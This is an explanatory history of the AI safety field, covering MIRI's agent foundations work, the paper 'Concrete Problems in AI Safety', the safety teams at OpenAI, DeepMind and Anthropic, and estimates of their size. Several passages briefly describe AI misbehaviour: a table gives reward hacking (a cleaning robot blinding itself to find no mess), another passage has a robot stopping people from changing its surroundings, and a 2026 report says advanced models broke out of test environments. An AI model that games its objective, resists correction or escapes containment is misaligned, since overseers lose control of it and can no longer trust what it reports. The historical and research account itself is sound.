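# Safety teams at frontier AI labs and the spread of mainstream machine learning culture in AI safety

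## What separated the early AI safety community from mainstream machine learning?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The subject took shape in the 2000s among a small number of philosophers, mathematicians and internet writers, and for years few of the people who built AI paid it much attention. Much of the work now happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, especially OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. From 2016 on, OpenAI and DeepMind, and later Anthropic, built safety teams, whose main job is to make the company's own systems safe or aligned. These teams worked like other machine learning groups, with code, experiments and large models.

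Around 2015, the people who worried about very capable AI and the people who were building AI had different ideas about what it takes to establish a claim.

### Benchmarks and arguments

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A researcher in 2015 usually entered the field through a doctorate and built a reputation by publishing at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists the practices that make the field's results credible: shared public benchmarks, the release of code and data, and peer review, though it is imperfect.

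ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how a benchmark can settle an argument. From 2010, teams competed each year to write the program that labelled the photographs most accurately. The winning error rate (the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five guesses) fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015, mostly thanks to deep neural networks. These results were enough to convince a sceptic that neural networks worked, even without a theory of why.

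The safety community was a network around a few institutes, a web forum and a philanthropic movement, and it trained its members differently from mainstream machine learning. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His essays drew readers to LessWrong, a forum where people post and analyze long arguments about reasoning, ethics and AI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum and was early to believe that AI might threaten human survival. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became its best-known funder.

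People in this network earned respect with a good argument or a theorem. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* traces this preference to the founders of effective altruism and the rationalist movement around LessWrong, largely academics and technology workers who prized careful reasoning and "lone genius" technical contributions. The community had academics from the beginning, but few of the prominent ones came from machine learning. Its most famous thought experiment, popularised in 2003 by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an argument that can't be scored on a benchmark. It describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, turns everything it can reach into them, including people.

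The early safety community also had a substantive reason to distrust benchmarks. Machine learning papers mostly report how well a system does on average. Navaie argues that alignment research has to show that a system will *not* do certain things, even rarely and even under untested conditions. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of machine learning, but it is little evidence of safety if the remaining 0.1% could include an irreversible catastrophe. This argument seems right, though it isn't a case for forum essays. Navaie concludes that alignment needs more adversarial testing and more independent checking than ordinary machine learning, but the safety community of 2015 had little of either.

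### A question that no experiment could settle

MIRI went furthest in working without experiments. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six problem areas, ranging from decision theory to "corrigibility", which means that a system lets people correct it. This kind of work soon became known as agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what an ideal or very capable agent would be, independent of current models. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that because little was known about how very capable systems would be built, it was useful to start by developing the concepts and theory that later engineers would need.

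The method was to simplify the problem. *What technical problems is MIRI working on?*, an explainer on the institute's work, gives the starting question as which parts of alignment we would still be unable to solve even if the problem were much easier. One simplified case replaces human values with a single goal, maximising the number of diamonds in the world. If a machine with only that goal can write an improved version of itself, the problem is to determine when it should switch the new version on.

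A machine that builds a more intelligent successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because it would then already be as clever as the successor. It therefore needs general grounds for trusting the successor. MIRI called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had noticed a similar difficulty in writing characters more intelligent than their author. In an idealised version, the machine acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic T, that the action serves its goal, and the successor follows the same rule. The machine could trust the successor if it could reason that the successor will act only on what T proves, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

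This fails at the middle step. Let □S mean "T proves S". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is that if T can prove □S → S ("if T proves S, then S is true") for some statement S, then T can already prove S. So a system that could prove this implication for every statement could also prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The machine can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than T, but that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system, so the systems get weaker with each generation.

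MIRI wanted to know what could justify a reasoner in trusting a mind that it cannot predict, and no experiment of the time could have answered that question. The learning systems of 2015 sorted photographs or played Atari games, and none of them designed successors or acted on proofs about them. Even a program that rewrote itself a thousand times without mishap would have shown only that one design had survived a thousand rewrites. However, nobody could show that future AI would resemble a machine that acts on proofs, and the large neural networks that came to dominate the field do not resemble one.

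Open Philanthropy funded MIRI but recorded strong reservations about its research. In 2016 MIRI gave its agenda the title "agent foundations", partly to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning systems, that it planned to pursue in parallel. MIRI reported a fair bit of overlap between these two agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by machine learning researchers. The two communities' institutions stayed separate for longer than their ideas did. As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest*, an outside view of the field, described AI safety as a nascent community with no conference of its own, though by then it regularly held workshops at the big machine learning conferences.

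### The Ahmed study

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* is the most detailed outside description of the safety community. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and politics, wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. The online journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024 in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*.

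The study is an ethnography that covered four sites, according to Princeton CITP's summary: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, which made grants with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and worked outwards to find out who did AI safety work. They found people from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and a shared canon of books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

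An "epistemic culture" is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used it to compare particle physicists with molecular biologists. Ahmed and her co-authors apply the term to AI safety and argue that effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and people who give great weight to the far future have merged into one community. They say four mechanisms sustain this community and strengthen one another.

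Online community-building brings people in through career advice and web forums. In the paper's hypothetical example, an undergraduate joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers that members have posted to a forum. Forecasting makes the work feel urgent, as members put dates and probabilities on future AI. The third mechanism is research papers. Ahmed told Overthink that much of this research is posted on web forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because everyone feels the urgency.

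Prizes are the last, and the FTX Future Fund's is a good example. In 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of expert forecasters found informative. (FTX went bankrupt within months, and Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay.) As Ahmed and her colleagues see it, a prize like this draws outsiders into the community's questions. This one also offered money to anyone who could show the fund that it was wrong, which closed groups rarely do.

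The study began in 2022, so its picture of 2015 is inferred from a later period. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she started it because she expected Bankman-Fried's money to boost a "tightly clustered community" she had known since graduate school. A search that starts from an effective altruist grant-maker will tend to find effective altruists. Ahmed is also a critic of the movement, and in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she describes "a pretty niche set of ideas" that has taken hold of policymakers' imaginations. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that they had gathered papers which struggled to find a home elsewhere, and that contributors helped review one another's work. Critics of AI safety object to similar practices in that field. These limits don't make the four mechanisms doubtful, since anyone can look at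 the forums and prizes, but they do bear on the stronger claim that one coherent community is behind them.

### The charge of insularity

Critics complain that people in the safety community fund, hire, befriend and read one another, and may mistake their agreement for evidence. Transformer, an outlet that itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, argues that funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, that many of them are friends or partners, and that a handful of ideas can come to set the field's priorities without much scrutiny. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits members who have gained "significant trust" from existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

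Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics viewed the safety community with the suspicion they would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who also writes on LessWrong, has warned the forum's users that some claims made there make established academics think they are at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people know least and are most confident.

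Members of the community reply that academia rejected them first. Krueger supports this account too. He told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People who cannot find supervisors, referees or grants for a subject will set up their own forums and look for their own donors. Members also say that conference review is too slow for AI. I found no survey that supports either account.

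Krueger and Saphra both report what they saw and heard, and their accounts are broadly compatible. The dismissal explains how the separate institutions began, but it explains less well why the Alignment Forum still ranks the trust of existing members above professional work on the subject.

The few available measurements bear only indirectly on the charge that the AI safety community was insular and prone to groupthink. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. But ethics researchers stayed within their field nearly as much as safety researchers did (68.2% of their collaborations against 73.5%), and the sample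 excludes work posted only to forums. On groupthink, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts in which the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, though a community can disagree internally and still pay little attention to outsiders.

The lab safety teams are said to have brought the habits of mainstream machine learning into this community: experiments, benchmarks, shared code, peer-reviewed papers, and hiring based on a research or engineering record. Ahmed and her co-authors describe influence in the opposite direction, as members of the community spread through the technology industry and brought their convictions with them. Both could have happened. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study from 2026, treats AI safety as a space between fields, which researchers with mixed credentials connect. If the labs opened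 the community up, their teams should include many people who never passed through its forums and fellowships, and researchers with no ties to it should be reading, checking and sometimes rejecting the teams' results. If the same people kept hiring and reading one another, the labs mainly gave them better equipment.

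## How did safety teams form inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic?

The safety teams at the three labs share much of their early history because a small group of researchers moved between them. Several of them set out their approach in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which turned worries about AI into tasks machine learning researchers could work on.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

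In the summer of 2016, many AI researchers did not want to discuss long-term risks. Conn (2016) described this reluctance when introducing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. She recalled watching four White House symposia on AI at which researchers kept insisting that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. In June, Amodei, then at Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, had published a paper with five others that made this position harder to defend.

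*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that arises when people give a system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other mistake in building it. It described five ways in which an imaginary office-cleaning robot could go wrong. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, which was then about six months old.

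| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and leaves out everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster route |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too expensive to check often | It cannot ask people about every object it might throw away |
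| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes disastrous trials | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It applies office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its method well in its treatment of side effects. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. But a robot that keeps this distance small will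 also try to stop people from changing anything, because their changes count too.

A better version compares the future that the robot's plan leads to with the future that would follow if the robot did nothing. This leaves out changes the robot didn't cause, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage. The penalty also depends on the choice of measure, because a spinning fan is constant by one measure and always changing by another.

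Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's power over its surroundings. An existing measure of this, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million homes, so this measure would not work as it stood either. But each of these proposals fails for a specific reason that other researchers can try to fix.

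The paper contained no new experiments but suggested some for every problem. For distributional shift, it proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it would also accurately report its uncertainty about noisy or accented speech. Existing recognisers made many errors on such recordings and were usually overconfident. A doctoral student in 2016 could have started on this right away, and other people could have scored the result.

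Bostrom's paperclip machine fails for much the same reason as the robot with the vase, because its objective includes only paperclips. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme scenarios unnecessary and warned that invoking them could lead to speculative, imprecise discussion. They described MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "Futurist Community" and placed MIRI's work at "a more philosophical level". In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) more bluntly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

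*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew on earlier discussion of AI safety outside mainstream machine learning. It presented reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal, and noted that MIRI had studied wireheading. It also credited informal writings on safety by two of its authors as an inspiration. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment work at the three labs, that Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several papers on agent foundations. So people who knew both communities did some of the work of restating safety ideas in machine learning terms. The paper's five problems left out one part of MIRI's agenda, the question of how a machine could justify trusting a more intelligent successor.

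### OpenAI's first safety team

Amodei, who had trained as a physicist and then worked on speech recognition, moved to OpenAI in 2016 and later led its safety team. Christiano, whose doctorate was in theoretical computer science, joined him there and made much of the case for the team's approach. He called it prosaic alignment, meaning work on aligning AI built with known methods such as deep learning, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

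Ngo explains that Christiano was arguing against people who thought it impossible to do meaningful work before anyone knew what powerful AI would look like, and against people who thought that systems built with known methods were probably impossible to align. If both groups were wrong, safety researchers had a reason to study the systems that companies were already building. Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that a better theory of intelligence might help to align neural networks that others had built without it. If that is right, prosaic alignment and agent foundations were never really alternatives.

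By about 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed several forms of scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work that is too hard or too long to check unaided. Christiano's version, iterated amplification, would combine many systems that imitate people into a more capable one. In practice, researchers spent much of their engineering effort training models to produce outputs that people prefer.

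The team's work was closely tied to the company's main research. Ngo reports that Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger successors to its first language model, GPT-1, and led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 specialised chips. Amodei did this partly because he thought safety research needed better models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on safety, later recalled that the team struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to make them stronger. Ngo believes that Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company.

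Schulman, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, mainly worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. By 2021 he was leading work on WebGPT, a language model that could search the internet. Ngo remembers him explaining that it counted as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web access.

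Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, and he now thinks that alignment research at the labs mostly sped up AI. His account combines things he saw, things colleagues told him and guesses about motives. The part about scaling is the best supported, since Amodei and Irving explained their reasoning to the writers of two books that he quotes. He treats the overlap between alignment and ordinary AI development as a gradual corruption. However, Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that anticipating safety problems would help researchers develop "increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems". This suggests that at least some of the team's founders did not see safety and usefulness as conflicting goals even at the start.

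Other researchers at OpenAI had more freedom than this history might suggest. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" and that the company still had room for research without a commercial use. As OpenAI gained customers, it also needed people to stop them from misusing its products. Ngo traces this work to attempts to prevent early users from generating pornography. A group called Safety Systems, led by Lilian Weng, later took it over.

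Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in 2021 and led a new alignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) summarises the team's programme as training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and eventually training them to do alignment research. Most of the team moved into a much more ambitious project in 2023.

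### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) within four years. Leike would lead the effort with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), existing methods would not be enough because they relied on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

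The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To do this, it would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests could detect them.

In the announcement, OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to make the switch. It also said in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it had been solved. So the company wanted outsiders to join the work and to judge it, though an announcement is only evidence of whom it hoped to attract.

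OpenAI also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. It also left the timing open, so the team could have received a fifth of that compute every year, a twentieth every year, or very little until the fourth year.

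Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%, however one counted. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. One source said instead that the shortage went back to the beginning.

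Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. But Leike wrote publicly at the same time that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Kahn's sources agreed that the team was short of compute even where they disagreed about the cause. The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its larger ideas.

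In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other parts of the company. Leike said in posts quoted by Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and described a different approach, which Kahn interprets as putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

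Leike went to Anthropic. Schulman followed in August to concentrate on alignment and "return to hands-on technical work", he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left. He did not think they had coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

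### OpenAI after 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team when its leader, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, resigned to have more freedom to publish, as Business Insider reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) A month earlier Altman had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist.

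Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven people whose task was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Despite the team's name, this task is different from alignment research, so the team's closure is weaker evidence of a retreat from such research than the end of Superalignment.

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety and research teams under a single leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports a memo to staff from the chief research officer, Mark Chen, saying that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs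 in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a report that the alignment teams for the most powerful models were going through a "messy" reorganisation while those models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI set up another team, Preparedness, in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams divide the work by subject.

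A reasonable argument for such a division is that specialists who work beside the engineers can change the system as it develops, while a separate team may write warnings that the engineers never act on. But The Next Web points out that no single team may have a complete view, and the people who assess a product may belong to the group trying to ship it. After the change, OpenAI still slowed down its next model in August because of the model's hacking abilities.

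OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports released with new models, criticised OpenAI in an article he wrote after leaving. He called its culture "broken" and said the company was moving from launch to launch without enough care, according to a summary in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

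### DeepMind

DeepMind's interest in safety began with Shane Legg, who founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Before then, Legg had been an early reader of LessWrong and had given talks on the dangers of AGI. He wrote his doctorate on the theory of machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Leike, who joined DeepMind a few years after it was founded, had also studied with Hutter. Legg and Leike both helped shape the labs' safety teams, and both came from a theoretical tradition that MIRI's researchers also drew on.

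When Ngo arrived at DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded two teams. The technical AGI safety team worked on alignment, and the AGI team, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", tried to make progress towards AGI. The AGI team trained AI systems to control figures in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to repeat parts of evolution by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia.

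Both teams took AGI more seriously than most of DeepMind did, which made recruitment difficult. By Ngo's account, the safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds, while the AGI team consisted mostly of research engineers because few research scientists wanted to join. This counts against the idea that lab safety teams were mainstream machine learning groups from the beginning. However, it is one person's memory of one period, and the safety team's hires could have come from mathematics or physics rather than through LessWrong.

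The safety team was also peripheral to DeepMind's main research. The company's senior scientists expected progress to come from new algorithms and agents that learn in simulated environments. They paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models, which depended more on engineering. In 2019 Leike told the safety team that AGI might be about six years away, and Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic to this view.

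Irving helped change this when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, although he could not explicitly tell his new colleagues so. Hassabis held that a system that learns only from words lacks a connection to the real world, and Irving countered that language records the knowledge of people, who do have that connection. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and the methods later contributed to Gemini, its main commercial model.

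Some researchers defended this work by saying that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because alignment researchers at all three labs went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That was inconsistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that the researchers were insincere. They could have believed that a language model with some reinforcement learning was still safer than an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone.

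Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and by 2024 DeepMind's old technical AGI safety team had become the new company's AGI Safety & Alignment team. One part of the team did alignment research, including scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Another part tested new models for dangerous abilities. Anca Dragan, a robotics professor at Berkeley, led the larger safety organisation that included the team and also handled safety training for Gemini. Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, had a background in both academic computer science and the AI safety community. He had a computer science doctorate from Berkeley and had written for the Alignment Forum for years. Transformer reports that the team has since pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

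### Anthropic

In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Olah and Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who had worked on how language models improve with size. OpenAI and DeepMind had added safety teams to companies with broader research programmes, but Anthropic's founders presented safety as the reason for the company, so its safety team is harder to separate from its main research.

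Their argument appears in Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", which Ngo quotes at some length. It divides most earlier alignment research into work on specialised systems, tests of a method on a small part of the problem, and theory. The paper argues that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs "a good excuse for not doing so". It says researchers had one when capable general-purpose AI did not exist, but large language models removed it. The company therefore proposed to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to use it to study alignment.

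Ngo replies that the assistant did not exist either until Anthropic built it. The company was creating a more capable product, the predecessor of its chatbot Claude, to have something to align. He finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly. He adds that Amodei, by racing ahead at OpenAI, had helped create the competition that Anthropic later cited as a reason for its own work.

These two positions are partly about different questions. Researchers can learn things from large models that they could never learn from small ones, and the paper makes a strong case for studying large models. But a company concerned about safety doesn't necessarily have to build them, since researchers could in principle study other companies' models. In practice outsiders often could not get enough access, and David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to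 study the best models. Transformer adds that access varies inside the companies too, with some employees reporting little more than academics have. The founders' case therefore depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier made the race faster. Ngo does not claim to know whether faster progress in AI has been bad for the world, but he accuses Anthropic of ignoring many of the harmful effects of its strategy. He also gives the company credit for holding Claude back until after ChatGPT came out.

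He also makes an exception for some of its research, praising the early work of Olah's team on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. By 2025 this team was one of several safety groups at Anthropic. Alignment Science studied how to train and oversee models, the Frontier Red Team tested them for dangerous abilities, Societal Impacts examined how people used them, and Safeguards worked against misuse of the company's products.

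Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic, his third lab, to work on alignment. Ngo suspects that Leike played a significant part in Anthropic's push to automate alignment research, which had been the Superalignment team's aim. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. According to The Next Web, he stayed on after that summer's reorganisation to work on self-improving AI systems.

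## How large are the teams, and whom do they hire?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish figures for their safety staff, so outsiders have to estimate them. One recent estimate is that Anthropic had 40 people doing safety research in 2025, while another is that it had 119 safety staff in early 2026. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of safety work. Depending on the definition, the labs employ either a small part of the field or nearly half of it.

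### Two estimates of the safety staff

Stephen McAleese made the lower estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post about the whole field. He listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research, or used to, and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. An FTE is one person's full-time work. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". His total was 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, about twice his 2022 estimate of 300.

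He put 40 of them at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The largest team in his table, with 50 people, was at the British government's AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had 31. Only eight people, at three small organisations, still worked on agent foundations. He listed MIRI as having ended its technical research in 2024 and, in a separate table, as an advocacy group from that year.

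McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader was surprised by his low figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, McAleese agreed that he might have underestimated them, because both companies were growing fast and other employees might work on safety some of the time. Another reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 members. The figure for OpenAI also looks low compared with the roughly 25 people still on the Superalignment team when it ended, although many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024.

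McAleese's figures for earlier years are less reliable. He assumed that each organisation had been its present size since it was founded, so his model includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, when the company was new. After a reader recalled at most 30 people in the field in 2015, McAleese agreed that his estimate of about 50 was too high. The field has therefore probably grown faster than the 21% a year he calculated.

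The higher estimate appeared in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson that Mint reprinted. The labs would not give Olson their figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count the people who work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 such people among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Olson gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119.

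Glass.ai used a broad definition. Besides alignment researchers, it counted people who keep AI tools secure, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people to report flaws. But it will have missed employees who don't describe their work online, so its count could be too high or too low.

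OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none of them offered a better number. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and DeepMind said that an extensive team contributed across the company.

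Anthropic's objection is reasonable. An engineer who trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team and have a title that doesn't mention safety. OpenAI's safety staff probably became harder to count in July 2026, when the company put safety and research under one leader. But only the labs can check such claims, and each could publish a figure using any definition it considers fair.

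Olson sees the numbers as evidence that the labs care less about safety than they claim. The 373 people are about 3.4% of the workforce. However, most employees of these companies don't do research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Open roles are a poor guide to existing staff, but a company hiring this many salespeople could double its safety research staff and still have a smaller percentage of its employees working on safety.

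Olson also says that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which won Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize. She uses this as an example of publicity out of proportion to effort, but it is also a reason not to judge the importance of a company's research by how many people work on it.

### How much of the field works at the labs?

In McAleese's count, the three labs employ 85 of the field's 604 technical researchers, or 14%. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's figure of 373 raises the total to 892 and the labs' share to 42%. Glass.ai's figure includes xAI, which McAleese doesn't list. Leaving xAI out would lower the share by less than one percentage point for every ten people it employs on safety.

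The 42% is biased towards the labs because the count uses a broad definition of safety for them and a narrow one for everyone else. Nobody searched LinkedIn for people who work on AI security or misuse at universities, banks or other technology companies. McAleese separately counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, 20 of them at OpenAI and DeepMind. Including them lowers the labs' share to about 27%.

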